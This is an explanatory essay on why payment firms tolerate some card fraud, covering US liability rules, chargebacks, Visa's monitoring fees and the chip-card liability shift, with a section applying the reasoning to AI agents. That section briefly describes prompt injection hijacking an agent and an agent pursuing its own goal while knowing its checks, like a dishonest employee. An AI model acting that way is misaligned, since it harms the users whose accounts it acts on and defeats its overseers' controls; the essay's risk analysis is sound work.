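# Tolerable Residual Risk for AI Agents, Compared with Payment Fraud

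## Why payment firms accept some fraud, and what the same question asks of AI agents

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, a definition close to the one in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary. Any organisation that handles money or runs software carries some, because at some point a further safeguard costs more than the harm it would prevent. Payment cards are an unusually clear case because banks and shops put a price on each fraud, agree in advance who pays, and keep trading. Companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, browsing or running code rather than only answering questions, now face a similar choice with much less experience of what goes wrong. Whether they can reach a similar arrangement depends on what makes the card arrangement work.

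### The parties to a card payment

A card payment usually involves five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer, the acquirer and the network. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card and holds the account. The acquirer is the bank or processor that accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the issuer and the acquirer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024), the merchant's processor sends the payment details to the acquirer, which routes them over the network to the issuer. The money then moves from the issuer to the acquirer, and the merchant pays a fee, typically 1 to 3 percent of the sale. American Express and Discover run a simpler system in which one company is the network, issuer and acquirer.

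The fraud is also simple. A thief obtains a card number, orders something from an online shop and receives it before anyone notices. Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who worked for several years at the payments company Stripe, estimates in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022) that this fraud costs roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year worldwide. In the United States, the cardholder usually gets the money back from the issuer, the issuer seeks it from the acquirer, and the acquirer seeks it from the merchant. The merchant generally absorbs the loss as an ordinary business expense, and lawyers are rarely involved.

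### The case for a level above zero

Merchants accept some fraud, and McKenzie claims that the best amount for a merchant is greater than zero. A fraud target of zero would be as foolish as a marketing budget of zero, because the measures that stop thieves also burden honest customers. For example, a shop that required a handshake before every sale would stop most international fraud gangs, whose members live too far away, but it would lose most of its customers for the same reason.

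Real measures have the same drawback on a smaller scale. Asking for a billing address helps a shop verify the buyer, but each extra field on the checkout form means fewer people finish the purchase. Letting people buy without an account brings in sales but leaves the shop without the history it needs to tell a regular customer from a stranger. In *Fraud levels are a policy choice* (2024), McKenzie calls some friction "load-bearing" and gives the example of Amazon, which makes customers retype their full card number when they add a new delivery address. This annoys people who have just moved house, but it stops a thief who has broken into an account, because the account shows only the last four digits.

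McKenzie credits the idea to Dan Davies, whose book *Lying for Money* describes fraud as an "equilibrium quantity". Davies argues that an economy must check some things but cannot check everything, so the amount of checking it pays for determines the amount of fraud it gets. The book's reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* considered this its most important idea. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), the economist Gary Becker had already asked how many offences of any kind society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. He proposed choosing the level of enforcement that minimises the total social loss from offences, including the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. A shop would not subtract the offender's gain from the victim's harm, as Becker did, but it can still choose the level of enforcement that minimises its own total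 loss.

### The rule, and an invented shop

For a merchant the sum has three terms. Let *s* stand for how strictly the shop screens its orders. Then

total cost(*s*) = fraud losses(*s*) + cost of prevention(*s*) + profit lost on good customers(*s*).

Stricter screening reduces fraud losses but generally increases lost profit and spending on tools and staff. The merchant should keep tightening as long as the next step saves more in fraud than it adds in these other costs. This would eliminate fraud only if preventing the last of it cost less than the losses it would cause.

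The following figures are invented. A shop sells $10 million of goods a year and can choose among three levels of screening.

| Screening | Fraud losses | Cost of prevention | Profit lost on good customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Moderate | $20,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | $60,000 |
| Strict | $5,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | $185,000 |

Moderate screening costs the shop least overall, even though the shop still loses 0.2 percent of its sales to fraud, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Moving from no screening to moderate screening prevents $80,000 of fraud and costs $40,000. Moving from moderate to strict screening would prevent another $15,000 of fraud but cost another $140,000. A manager whose bonus depended only on the fraud figure would still choose strict screening, leaving the company $125,000 a year worse off than with moderate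 screening.

The last term of the sum explains why McKenzie expects high-margin sellers to tolerate more fraud. Video game companies, streaming services and software firms often keep 90 percent or more of each sale, so turning away a good customer costs them nearly the full price. Sellers of phones and game consoles earn much less on each sale, and thieves can easily resell the goods. These sellers may review every new order by hand and hold a first order until someone has spoken to the buyer.

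If the invented shop keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales, its $25,000 of lost profit corresponds to $100,000 of good orders turned away. A seller with a 90 percent margin would lose $90,000 on the same orders. Moderate screening would then cost a total of $125,000, and the cheapest policy would be no screening, with fraud at 1 percent of sales. No screening becomes the cheapest policy once the margin exceeds 65 percent. This calculation probably understates the difference between high-margin and low-margin sellers because it holds fraud losses fixed. A stolen software licence costs its seller very little to replace, while a stolen phone costs the shop most of its price.

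Merchants do seem to weigh these three terms against one another. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online merchants. The fraud managers among them ranked reducing fraud, improving the customer's experience and minimising operating costs, and for the first time statistically equal shares put each aim first. On average, they estimated that they lose 3.5 percent of online revenue to fraud and reject 5.2 percent of orders on suspicion of fraud. In Visa's edition of the report, 65 percent of merchants put their rate of false positives, good orders that they treat as fraud, between 2 and 10 percent. These figures are merchants' own unaudited estimates, and a merchant can hardly know how many of the people it refused were honest.

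Members of the council, most of them large companies, reported losing 0.6 percent of revenue to fraud and rejecting 2.8 percent of orders. A firm cannot reduce both fraud and refusals just by making its screening stricter or looser. It needs either better data and tools or an easier mix of goods and customers. Fewer than 70 members took part, and they sell more digital goods than the other large firms in the survey, so the comparison does not settle which explanation matters more. It does suggest that the tolerable level of fraud is not fixed, and that a shop can lower it by learning to tell thieves from customers more accurately.

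A more serious limitation is that the rule gives the right answer for everyone only if the party that chooses the screening also bears all three costs. Suppose the invented shop could pass 80 percent of its fraud losses to somebody else. Its own costs would then be $20,000 without screening and $44,000 with moderate screening, so it would stop screening, and the total loss to all parties would rise from $60,000 to $100,000. McKenzie concedes this for identity theft, where companies can "spend other people's risk budgets", and sees substantial room for regulation there.

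The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument about accident law. According to Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the combined cost of injuries, avoiding them, spreading the losses and running the system. In his view, the law should do this by placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the least expense.

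### How an agent's failures differ from a stolen card

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools, so that it can take a range of actions at its own discretion. Some of these systems run with little or no human oversight. In the survey, Visa found that 19 percent of merchants had a plan and the technology in place to accept payments made by agents, and another 63 percent were exploring or building it. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for AI Agents* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new kinds of security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. When people keep useful work from agents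 because of this worry, they lose its benefits, much as payment firms lose good business when they turn away legitimate customers to prevent fraud.

An agent can make mistakes, such as ordering the wrong size, misreading a price or deleting the wrong file, even when no attacker is involved and it has no misaligned goals. *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to NIST by Princeton researchers, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes.

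An attacker can also hijack an agent, for example through prompt injection, which is text placed in a web page, email or file that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. Even without tampering, an agent can pursue an unintended goal, for instance by following its instructions literally in a way that defeats their purpose. NIST lists this as a security risk alongside attacks from outside.

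McKenzie defines fraud as an abuse of trust that brings a loss to the victim and a gain to the fraudster. The gain matters because many defences work by making fraud unprofitable. A shop that sends a code to a buyer's phone, or requires a conversation before shipping an expensive order, places a small burden on an honest customer but a large one on a gang that wants to place thousands of orders. Becker likewise treats offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain from a crime with what they could gain elsewhere. An AI agent that buys the wrong thing by mistake has not made this comparison, so making fraud harder for criminals does not make the mistake rarer.

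Hijacking does involve a criminal, but much of card security consists of checking whether the person placing an order is the cardholder. A hijacked agent may be using the customer's own account and card, with permissions the customer freely gave, so its order can pass every identity check and still be one the customer never wanted. An agent pursuing its own goal is more like a dishonest employee than a thief with a stolen card number, because it already has access and may know what the checks are.

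The victim of card fraud loses money, which somebody can pay back, but an agent with access to email, files or company servers can also disclose, alter or delete data that has no obvious price. NIST warns that weaknesses in agent systems may in future endanger critical infrastructure or public safety.

### Six conditions for living with the losses

In the best case, card fraud is a managed equilibrium, a stable state in which harm persists at a measured rate, and known parties pay for it and adjust their safeguards as it changes. The invented shop could reach this state because its losses suited this approach and it could act on them. Six conditions drawn from the shop's arithmetic can serve as a working test, though they are not an industry standard.

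1. Losses per event are limited. A stolen card number buys one order or a few, and the shop can survive any of them. If one event could ruin whoever has to pay, a low annual average would be little comfort.

2. Events are frequent enough to measure. If the average theft comes to $100, the shop's $20,000 of fraud consists of 200 thefts a year, and a doubling of the rate would show up within a month or two. A manager cannot tune safeguards in this way against something that happens once in fifty years.

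3. Events are roughly independent. With 200 unconnected thefts a year, chance alone would typically move the count by about 14 (the square root of 200), or 7 percent, and the shop can budget for that. Correlated losses, which occur together because they share a cause, do not average out as the number of participants grows. A one-in-fifty chance each year of losing $1 million also has an expected cost of $20,000 a year, but setting aside $20,000 does not prepare a shop for it.

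4. Money can repair the harm. A refund puts a cardholder back more or less where they were before the theft. The rule adds fraud losses to software bills and lost profit, and the sum means something only if all of them are really in the same currency.

5. Someone able both to prevent the harm and to pay for it is identifiable. The shop that could pass on most of its losses stopped screening. The opposite case, a party that has to pay and can do nothing to prevent the harm, is no better, because its payments buy no improvement.

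6. Defenders learn as fast as attackers. A fraud rate stays at 0.2 percent only while the shop keeps up with new methods of theft. McKenzie, in *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes* (2026), reckons that the financial industry has paid at least tens of billions of dollars in "tuition" for what it knows about fraud, and observes that fraudsters favour new and fast-growing fields whose defenders have not yet paid theirs. Where an agent fails with no attacker involved, the race is between what its operators learn about its faults and how quickly they change the model or hand it new kinds of work.

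## American card rules: the $50 cap, chargebacks and shared losses

Cardholders can do little to prevent the theft of their card numbers from a shop's database, and American law limits them to a small share of the loss. Banks and merchants divide most of the rest under the card networks' private rules, then recover much of it through fees and prices.

### What a cardholder can lose

The $50 cap for credit cards comes from section 133 of the Truth in Lending Act and from Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the act. (McKenzie's essay credits Regulation E, which covers debit cards.) OpenJurist's *Liability of holder of credit card* dates section 133 to 1970. Under *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a cardholder owes at most the lesser of $50 and the value of what the thief obtained before the cardholder told the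 issuer.

Cardholders owe nothing for most online theft. An issuer may charge the $50 only if it gave the customer a way to prove their identity, such as a signature or fingerprint, and the thief used the card itself or that kind of proof to make the purchase. Typing a card number into a website does not meet the second condition, even with the expiry date and security code.

The protection applies only when the cardholder did not authorize the person using the card. A cardholder who lends a card to a relative must pay for whatever the relative buys, including purchases beyond the agreed limit, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the relative may no longer use it.

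Debit cards fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, and here the customer's liability grows with delay. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives these limits for a lost or stolen card:

| When the customer reports | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
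| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the theft | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days |

Suppose a thief takes $300 from an account in the two business days after the customer notices the loss, and $400 in the following week. A customer who reports within the two days owes $50. One who waits until the end of that week can owe $450, which is $50 for the first two days plus the later $400. If the customer also ignores the bank statements and the thief takes another $2,000 after the 60 days, the customer can owe that $2,000 too. To hold the customer liable for the later thefts, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented them. With a credit card, the same customer would owe at most $50.

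Carelessness does not raise these limits. The CFPB commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a customer who writes the PIN on the card and still keeps full protection.

Visa and Mastercard also promise cardholders "zero liability" for most unauthorised purchases, which removes even the $50. This promise is voluntary and has more exceptions than the law. *Regulation E and Cardholder Negligence* (Utah's Credit Unions, 2025) discusses a customer who kept the PIN with a debit card. It concludes that Regulation E still applied but Visa's promise might not, because Visa could treat keeping the two together as gross negligence.

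### One stolen-card purchase

Suppose a thief uses a stolen Visa number to buy $200 headphones from an online shop that paid $150 for them. The cardholder sees the charge a week later and calls the issuer.

Regulation Z requires the issuer to conduct a reasonable investigation only if it wants to hold the cardholder responsible. Even then, it could not reject the claim just because the cardholder refused to sign an affidavit or file a police report. The issuer could collect at most $50, and nothing for an online purchase like this one, so it has little reason to argue and credits the $200 to the account.

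The issuer then reports the fraud to Visa and, separately, files a dispute to get its money back. The dispute leads to a chargeback, the forced return of the payment. The issuer recovers the $200 from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the shop, usually with a handling fee. The shop has lost the headphones, which cost it $150, plus the shipping and the fee. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales, it needs another $600 of legitimate sales to cover the cost of the headphones alone.

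A merchant can sometimes avoid a chargeback or the loss from it. Albu (2026), in *payabl. and Visa launch dispute resolution tool for merchants*, describes a Visa service that lets merchants automatically refund a payment before the customer's complaint becomes a chargeback. The merchant avoids the dispute but still loses the money. A merchant can also contest a chargeback, for instance with records showing that the cardholder had bought from the same device before. For online purchases, a merchant can use 3-D Secure, a system through which the issuer checks the buyer's identity. If the issuer confirms the buyer, it cannot later file a fraud dispute. Berryman (2026), in *The fraud report is a third ledger*, explains that the loss then stays with the issuer.

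Putting the loss on merchants gives them a reason to buy better defences. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, modelled this choice. In a simplified form, let *x* be the probability that a thief is behind a payment, *L* the loss if nobody detects it, and *a* the merchant's share of that loss. The merchant chooses an effort *e*, which costs *C*(*e*) per transaction and detects fraud with probability *q*(*e*). Its expected cost per transaction is

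*a* · *x* · (1 − *q*(*e*)) · *L* + *C*(*e*).

The merchant does best by choosing the effort *e* at which *a* · *x* · *q*′(*e*) · *L* = *C*′(*e*). It therefore makes more effort when its share *a* of the losses is larger. When its share is small, it makes less, as the invented shop did when it stopped screening once it could pass on most of its losses.

Raising the merchants' share of fraud losses also leads some merchants to stop accepting cards. Creti and Verdier found that, when cardholders bear nothing, the split that earns the network the most can also be the best for society. This result depends on merchants being indifferent to risk and on the network leaving prevention to them. If the network also invests in prevention, it may push more of the loss onto merchants than is best for society. Real networks do invest, and Visa (2024) put its spending on fraud prevention and digital commerce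 infrastructure at more than $10 billion over five years. The model therefore supports making merchants pay for some fraud, but it doesn't show that the networks have chosen the right amount.

### How much is lost, and who pays

Card fraud cost issuers, merchants and processors worldwide $33.41 billion in 2024, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). Nilson is a trade publication that surveys more than 2,000 financial institutions and payment businesses. Cardholders spent or withdrew $51.92 trillion that year, so losses came to 6.4 cents per $100, down from 6.6 cents in 2023. Nilson expected the rate to have fallen again in 2025 (*Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*, 2026).

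Nilson also expects total losses to reach $48.5 billion in 2034 on card volume of about $84.8 trillion, or 5.7 cents per $100. Annual losses can therefore rise even while the industry gets better at preventing fraud.

The United States accounted for 26 percent of card volume worldwide in 2024 but 42 percent of fraud losses. It lost about 10 cents per $100 of volume, compared with 5 cents in the rest of the world. Nilson attributes the higher rate partly to Americans' heavy online shopping.

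The best evidence on who bears the loss covers debit and prepaid cards from large US banks. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, found that fraud losses were 17.6 cents per $100 of purchases (17.6 basis points). This is higher than the American rate implied by Nilson's figures, partly because the Federal Reserve counts cardholders' losses and leaves out cash withdrawals. About one purchase in 900 was fraudulent and the average fraud was $78, so the losses are small and frequent enough to be easy to measure and budget for.

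The rate itself has not been constant. It was 7.8 basis points in 2011 and more than doubled over the next decade, then barely moved between 2021 and 2023. The shares changed as well:

| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

Merchants' share of fraud losses grew mainly because people shop online more. Merchants bore 65 percent of the fraud losses on purchases made without presenting the card, and these purchases rose from about a tenth of all debit transactions in 2009 to a third in 2023.

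The cardholders' 21.8 percent is harder to reconcile with laws meant to protect them. Prepaid cards account for much of it. Fraud took 3.1 percent of the money spent on them, and cardholders bore more than half of that loss. But cardholders also bore about 14 percent of the losses on ordinary debit purchases over networks like Visa's and Mastercard's main ones, and about 21 percent over networks that traditionally require a PIN. Late reports, rejected claims and undisputed thefts could all contribute, but the Federal Reserve does not separate them. A legal cap on liability evidently does not guarantee that every victim gets the money back. These figures exclude credit cards, for which the law gives cardholders more protection.

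Merchants help cover the issuers' share of fraud losses through the interchange fee that the merchant's side pays the issuer on each purchase. On debit cards, these fees totaled $34.12 billion in 2023. Federal rules cap the debit fee for large banks at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the purchase, with another cent for banks that meet fraud-prevention standards. Including that cent, the cap on a $50 purchase is 24.5 cents. The Federal Reserve based the 5 basis points on issuers' fraud losses, according to its *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023). Those losses averaged 4.96 basis points in 2023, so the allowance almost exactly covered them.

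On this basis, the Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group, objects in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* that its members bear half the fraud losses and also prepay for fraud through fees. The two payments cover different losses, so merchants are not paying twice for the same theft. But the coalition is right that the 49.9 percent understates what merchants contribute. Adding the 5-basis-point allowance to the 8.75 basis points they lose directly gives nearly 14 of the 17.6 basis points. The sum is rough because the cap does not apply to most prepaid cards.

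Merchants in turn recover what they can through their prices. This loss pooling spreads individual losses over many participants, so each person contributes little. If all debit-card losses reached prices, someone who spent $10,000 a year would pay about $18 towards them. People who pay cash would contribute too, since most shops charge them the same prices.

### The level Visa tolerates

Pooling has a weakness. A shop that lets in a great deal of fraud imposes costs on issuers and cardholders that its own losses do not fully reflect. Visa deals with this by setting a numerical limit and charging for breaches. Its Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program covers purchases made without presenting the card, and Visa calculates a monthly ratio for each acquirer and merchant:

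ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions.

Disputes here include complaints that have nothing to do with theft, such as goods that never arrived. Each part of the ratio is a number of transactions, so a $5 theft weighs as much as a $5,000 one. A theft that the issuer both reports and disputes counts twice. According to Digital Transactions, a trade publication, Visa introduced this double counting in May 2025, and raised the limits and cut the fees to compensate. On 1 April 2026 it lowered the limit for merchants from 2.2 percent to 1.5 percent in the United States, Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* gives the resulting scale:

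| Party | Monthly ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to just under 0.7% | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | $8 |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | $8 |

These terms still appear to be in force. Berryman gave the same merchant limit for the EU in late October 2026, and PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* lists no later change to the limits or fees.

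In these regions a merchant must also have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month before the limit applies. Suppose a large shop has 200,000 online Visa sales a month. If thieves place 1,000 of those orders, and issuers both report and dispute each one, Visa counts 2,000 reports and disputes. Another 1,000 disputes over late or faulty goods bring the total to 3,000, exactly 1.5 percent of sales, and the shop's fee for the month is $24,000. With one dispute fewer, the shop would owe nothing, provided its acquirer stayed within its own limit. Fees start only after a second breach within 12 months, as the payment processor Checkout.com explains in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

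The limit is well above the usual level of fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, roughly 0.18 percent of debit purchases made without presenting the card were fraudulent in 2023. Even if each is counted twice, the rate is about 0.35 percent, less than a quarter of the merchant limit. The programme therefore lets most merchants decide how much screening to do and puts pressure on the outliers.

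Acquirers have a lower limit than merchants because an acquirer's ratio is an average across many merchants, good and bad. Visa charges the acquirer a fee. According to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*, the acquirer may pass it on to the merchants responsible. PayPal warns that if an acquirer exceeds its limit, merchants with a ratio of only 0.5 percent will have to pay as well. The limit gives acquirers a reason to supervise merchants or drop the worst of them, which issuers and cardholders cannot do.

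The charge also applies to merchants that don't bear the loss. Berryman points out that when 3-D Secure shifts a loss to the issuer, it blocks the dispute, but the issuer must still report the fraud and Visa still counts the report. Merchants therefore still have a reason to prevent fraud when the issuer bears the loss.

Early results look good, though they come from Visa. Fabara (2026) reported in *What's possible when the payments ecosystem moves together on security* that the ratio among acquirers over the limits fell by 45 percent in one quarter. Fabara, Visa's chief risk officer, credits wider use of fraud tools, closer supervision of merchants and a move away from risky business. Some of the fall may have causes other than reduced fraud. Visa leaves out disputes that merchants refund early, so a merchant can improve its ratio by refunding more complaints. Acquirers that Visa picked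 out after an unusually bad month would also tend to improve without doing anything.

### When banks could blame the customer

British banks once had much more freedom to refuse refunds. In the 1980s and early 1990s, customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine withdrawals that they had not made. Banks often replied that their systems could not be at fault, so the customer must have been careless with the PIN or be lying. John Munden, a police officer, was tried for attempted fraud after he complained about withdrawals from his account. He was convicted in 1994 and cleared on appeal in 1996.

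Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, investigated such disputes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and found that many frauds exploited simple mistakes by the banks. One large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could put a victim's account number on his own card and empty the victim's account with his own PIN.

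In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer had authorised a disputed withdrawal. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that this made American banks more careful. They spent less on security than European banks, he wrote, but used the money more effectively and suffered less fraud. British banks that could blame the customer had less reason to look for their own mistakes and lost the information that honest complaints would have given them.

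This is a plausible account of how liability affects security, but a comparison of a few countries cannot prove it. Banks that deny a fraud happened will not count it, so the early British figures are unreliable. Liability is also only one influence on fraud. Creti and Verdier reproduce estimates from 2010 that put losses at about 9 cents per $100 in both Britain and the United States, and at little more than 2 cents in Spain and Australia.

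The usual objection to the American approach is that customers who never pay for fraud have no reason to be careful. Creti and Verdier note a general result from the economics of accident law that victims gain nothing by taking precautions if the injurer always compensates them in full. David Robertson, Nilson's publisher, considers consumers "the weakest link" in the fight against fraud because criminals now trick so many of them into giving up their card details. It is unclear how much refunds contribute to this problem. Victims still lose time and the use of their card, and many of these tricks would fool a careful person.

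Dishonesty is a more serious problem for merchants. The buyer of the $200 headphones could keep them and tell the bank that a thief had placed the order. Anderson cited an estimate that false claims about cash machines cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. But banks could put cameras in their cash machines, and had good reason to because they paid the claims. An online shop has no camera, and the card issuer can usually pass the cost to the shop without investigating.

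Nobody has a reliable count of these false claims. Visa reported in 2024 that consumers had disputed about $11 billion of charges with American issuers in a year, up from $7.2 billion in 2019. Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026) puts the number of disputes Visa handled worldwide in 2025 at 106 million. Both figures include false claims, real thefts and ordinary disagreements over goods.

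Regulation E partly addresses the problem of carelessness by making customers pay more only if they report late. It uses this test because a customer can easily report a lost card, and the bank may have no other way of finding out. Liability does not depend on how well the customer guarded a PIN, a test that would let banks return to the arguments that British banks used.

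## The chip-card liability shift

Until October 2015, the issuer generally bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit card in an American shop. The card networks then introduced a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to the party that did not use a specified safeguard, in this case chip cards and terminals that could read them. Banks and shops replaced most of their equipment within a few years, but the effect on fraud is much less clear.

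### Why a chip is harder to copy than a stripe

A magnetic stripe holds the account number, the expiry date and a verification code that the issuer uses to check the card. The code is the same for every payment. Sullivan writes in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that a thief needs only a computer and a device that reads and writes stripes to copy this data onto another card, such as a gift card. When the thief pays with the copy, the issuer receives the same data that the real card would have sent.

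A chip calculates a new code for each payment. If *k* is a secret key that only the chip and the issuer have, and *n* is a number that changes with every payment, then

code = *F*ₖ(card data, *n*).

The issuer does the same calculation and refuses the payment if the codes differ or if it has seen the code before. A thief who records one payment gets a code that no longer works, and cannot calculate the next one without *k*. France's first cards under EMV, the international chip standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, used a fixed code instead, and thieves learned to reprogram them so that some payments went through with any PIN.

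Chips don't protect online purchases, where the buyer types in the card number. Most chip cards also have a magnetic stripe for older terminals, so a thief can copy the stripe and look for a terminal that accepts the copy.

### Why neither side wanted to go first

Issuers pay for chip cards and merchants pay for terminals, but the cards and terminals are useless without each other. *Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) describes how merchants in Britain faced most of the cost, while issuers stood to get most of the savings from reduced fraud.

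Suppose, with invented figures, that counterfeit cards used at one shop cost issuers $1,000 a year. A chip terminal would cost the shop $400 a year, and chips for its customers' cards would cost issuers $200. Together, the terminal and chips would prevent that $1,000 of fraud for $600. But the shop would pay $400 and save nothing, so it keeps its old terminal, and the issuers have no reason to spend $200 on chips that the shop cannot read.

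A liability shift solves this problem by giving both sides a reason to upgrade without having to trust the other to do so. An issuer that adds chips avoids the $1,000 loss whether or not the shop installs a chip terminal, because either the terminal stops the fraud or the shop pays for it. Once the cards have chips, the shop can avoid a $1,000 loss by spending $400 on a terminal.

### The October 2015 rule

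The American networks announced the change in 2011 and 2012, without a government mandate. U.S. Payments Forum's *Understanding the U.S. EMV Liability Shifts* (2017) sets out who bears the loss when a thief uses a counterfeit copy of a customer's card in a shop:

| Customer's real card | Shop's terminal | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer |
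| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant, through its acquirer |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer |

The liability shift moves the loss from the issuer to the shop only when a thief uses a copy of a chip card's magnetic stripe at a shop that can read only stripes. Suppose the thief uses the copy to buy a $500 television. If the shop can read only stripes, the issuer can recover the $500 from the shop through a chargeback. If the shop can read chips, the sale goes through only if the terminal falls back to the stripe and the issuer approves the payment, so the issuer keeps the loss.

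The rule did not cover online sales, and most networks delayed it for fuel pumps until October 2020. For lost or stolen cards, Mastercard, American Express and Discover moved the loss to the merchant if the card was set up to prefer a PIN and the terminal could not take one. Visa left these losses with the issuer.

*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compares a year before the shift with the year after it. Merchants' fraud losses on in-person purchases without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. After the shift, merchants lost more than 9 basis points on magnetic-stripe payments and about 0.02 basis points on chip payments. Total fraud on stripe payments had not risen, so the increase was mainly due to losses moving from card issuers to merchants.

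Some of these merchants had already bought chip terminals but were still waiting for the certification they needed to use them. Visa gave merchants temporary relief by barring chargebacks for counterfeit purchases under $25 and later limiting how many chargebacks an issuer could make on one account.

The incentive to invest worked. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) that chips were used for under 5 percent of in-person card payments in 2015 and nearly 90 percent of those on credit and ordinary debit cards by 2022.

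### Britain's earlier change

Britain made the same change on 1 January 2005, though King dates it to July. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time that fewer than half of almost 500 shops surveyed were ready. Britain also required customers to enter a PIN, so a thief with a stolen card needed the PIN as well, and losses from lost and stolen cards fell by 61 percent between 2004 and 2010.

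Counterfeiting took longer to fall. Sullivan reports that losses on counterfeit British cards rose from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008, because thieves copied the magnetic stripes and used the copies at terminals that still accepted stripes, especially abroad. Losses on internet, phone and mail orders rose from £183 million to £328 million over the same years. Both then declined as more of Europe adopted chips and more British online shops added identity checks. Total card fraud fell from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011.

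Pinsent Masons (2005) reports that APACS, the British payments association, was already blaming chip cards for driving thieves online. But people were also shopping online much more. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009) reports that remote fraud losses rose by 243 percent between 2001 and 2008, while online shopping rose by 524 percent. Losses per pound spent online probably fell, though the fraud figure includes phone and mail orders and the shopping figure does not.

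### What happened to American debit cards

The most detailed American evidence is in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026), which uses Federal Reserve data on non-prepaid debit cards from 2011 to 2023. The fraud figures come from banks subject to the cap on debit fees, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of non-prepaid debit spending.

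Hayashi distinguishes two types of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to authorise a payment and another to clear it. These networks use the same systems as credit cards and traditionally relied on a signature. Single-message networks, such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse, use one message for both. They grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally require a PIN. In 2023 each type carried roughly half of in-person debit spending.

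In-person fraud that year was 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks and 5.1 on single-message ones, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The foreign figures include credit cards, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Hayashi's 2025 and 2026 studies together give these rates for the main types of in-person fraud, in basis points:

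| Fraud and network type | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, dual-message | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Counterfeit, single-message | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen, dual-message | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Lost or stolen, single-message | 1.1 | 1.6 | about 2.2 |

The counterfeiting rate on dual-message networks fell at first, to 6.6 basis points in 2017, but had returned to its starting level by 2021. The total in-person fraud rate on these networks rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021 before falling to 14.2. On single-message networks, it fell from 6.5 to 3.7 over the same period, then rose to 5.1.

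The division of in-person losses also changed between 2021 and 2023. On dual-message networks, losses fell by 1.0 basis point for merchants and 0.2 for issuers but rose by 0.8 for cardholders. On single-message networks, they rose by 1.0 for issuers, 0.3 for cardholders and 0.1 for merchants. Cardholders' losses had been growing for years, and the cause is still unknown. Neither the law nor the networks' rules on cardholder protection changed between 2011 and 2021.

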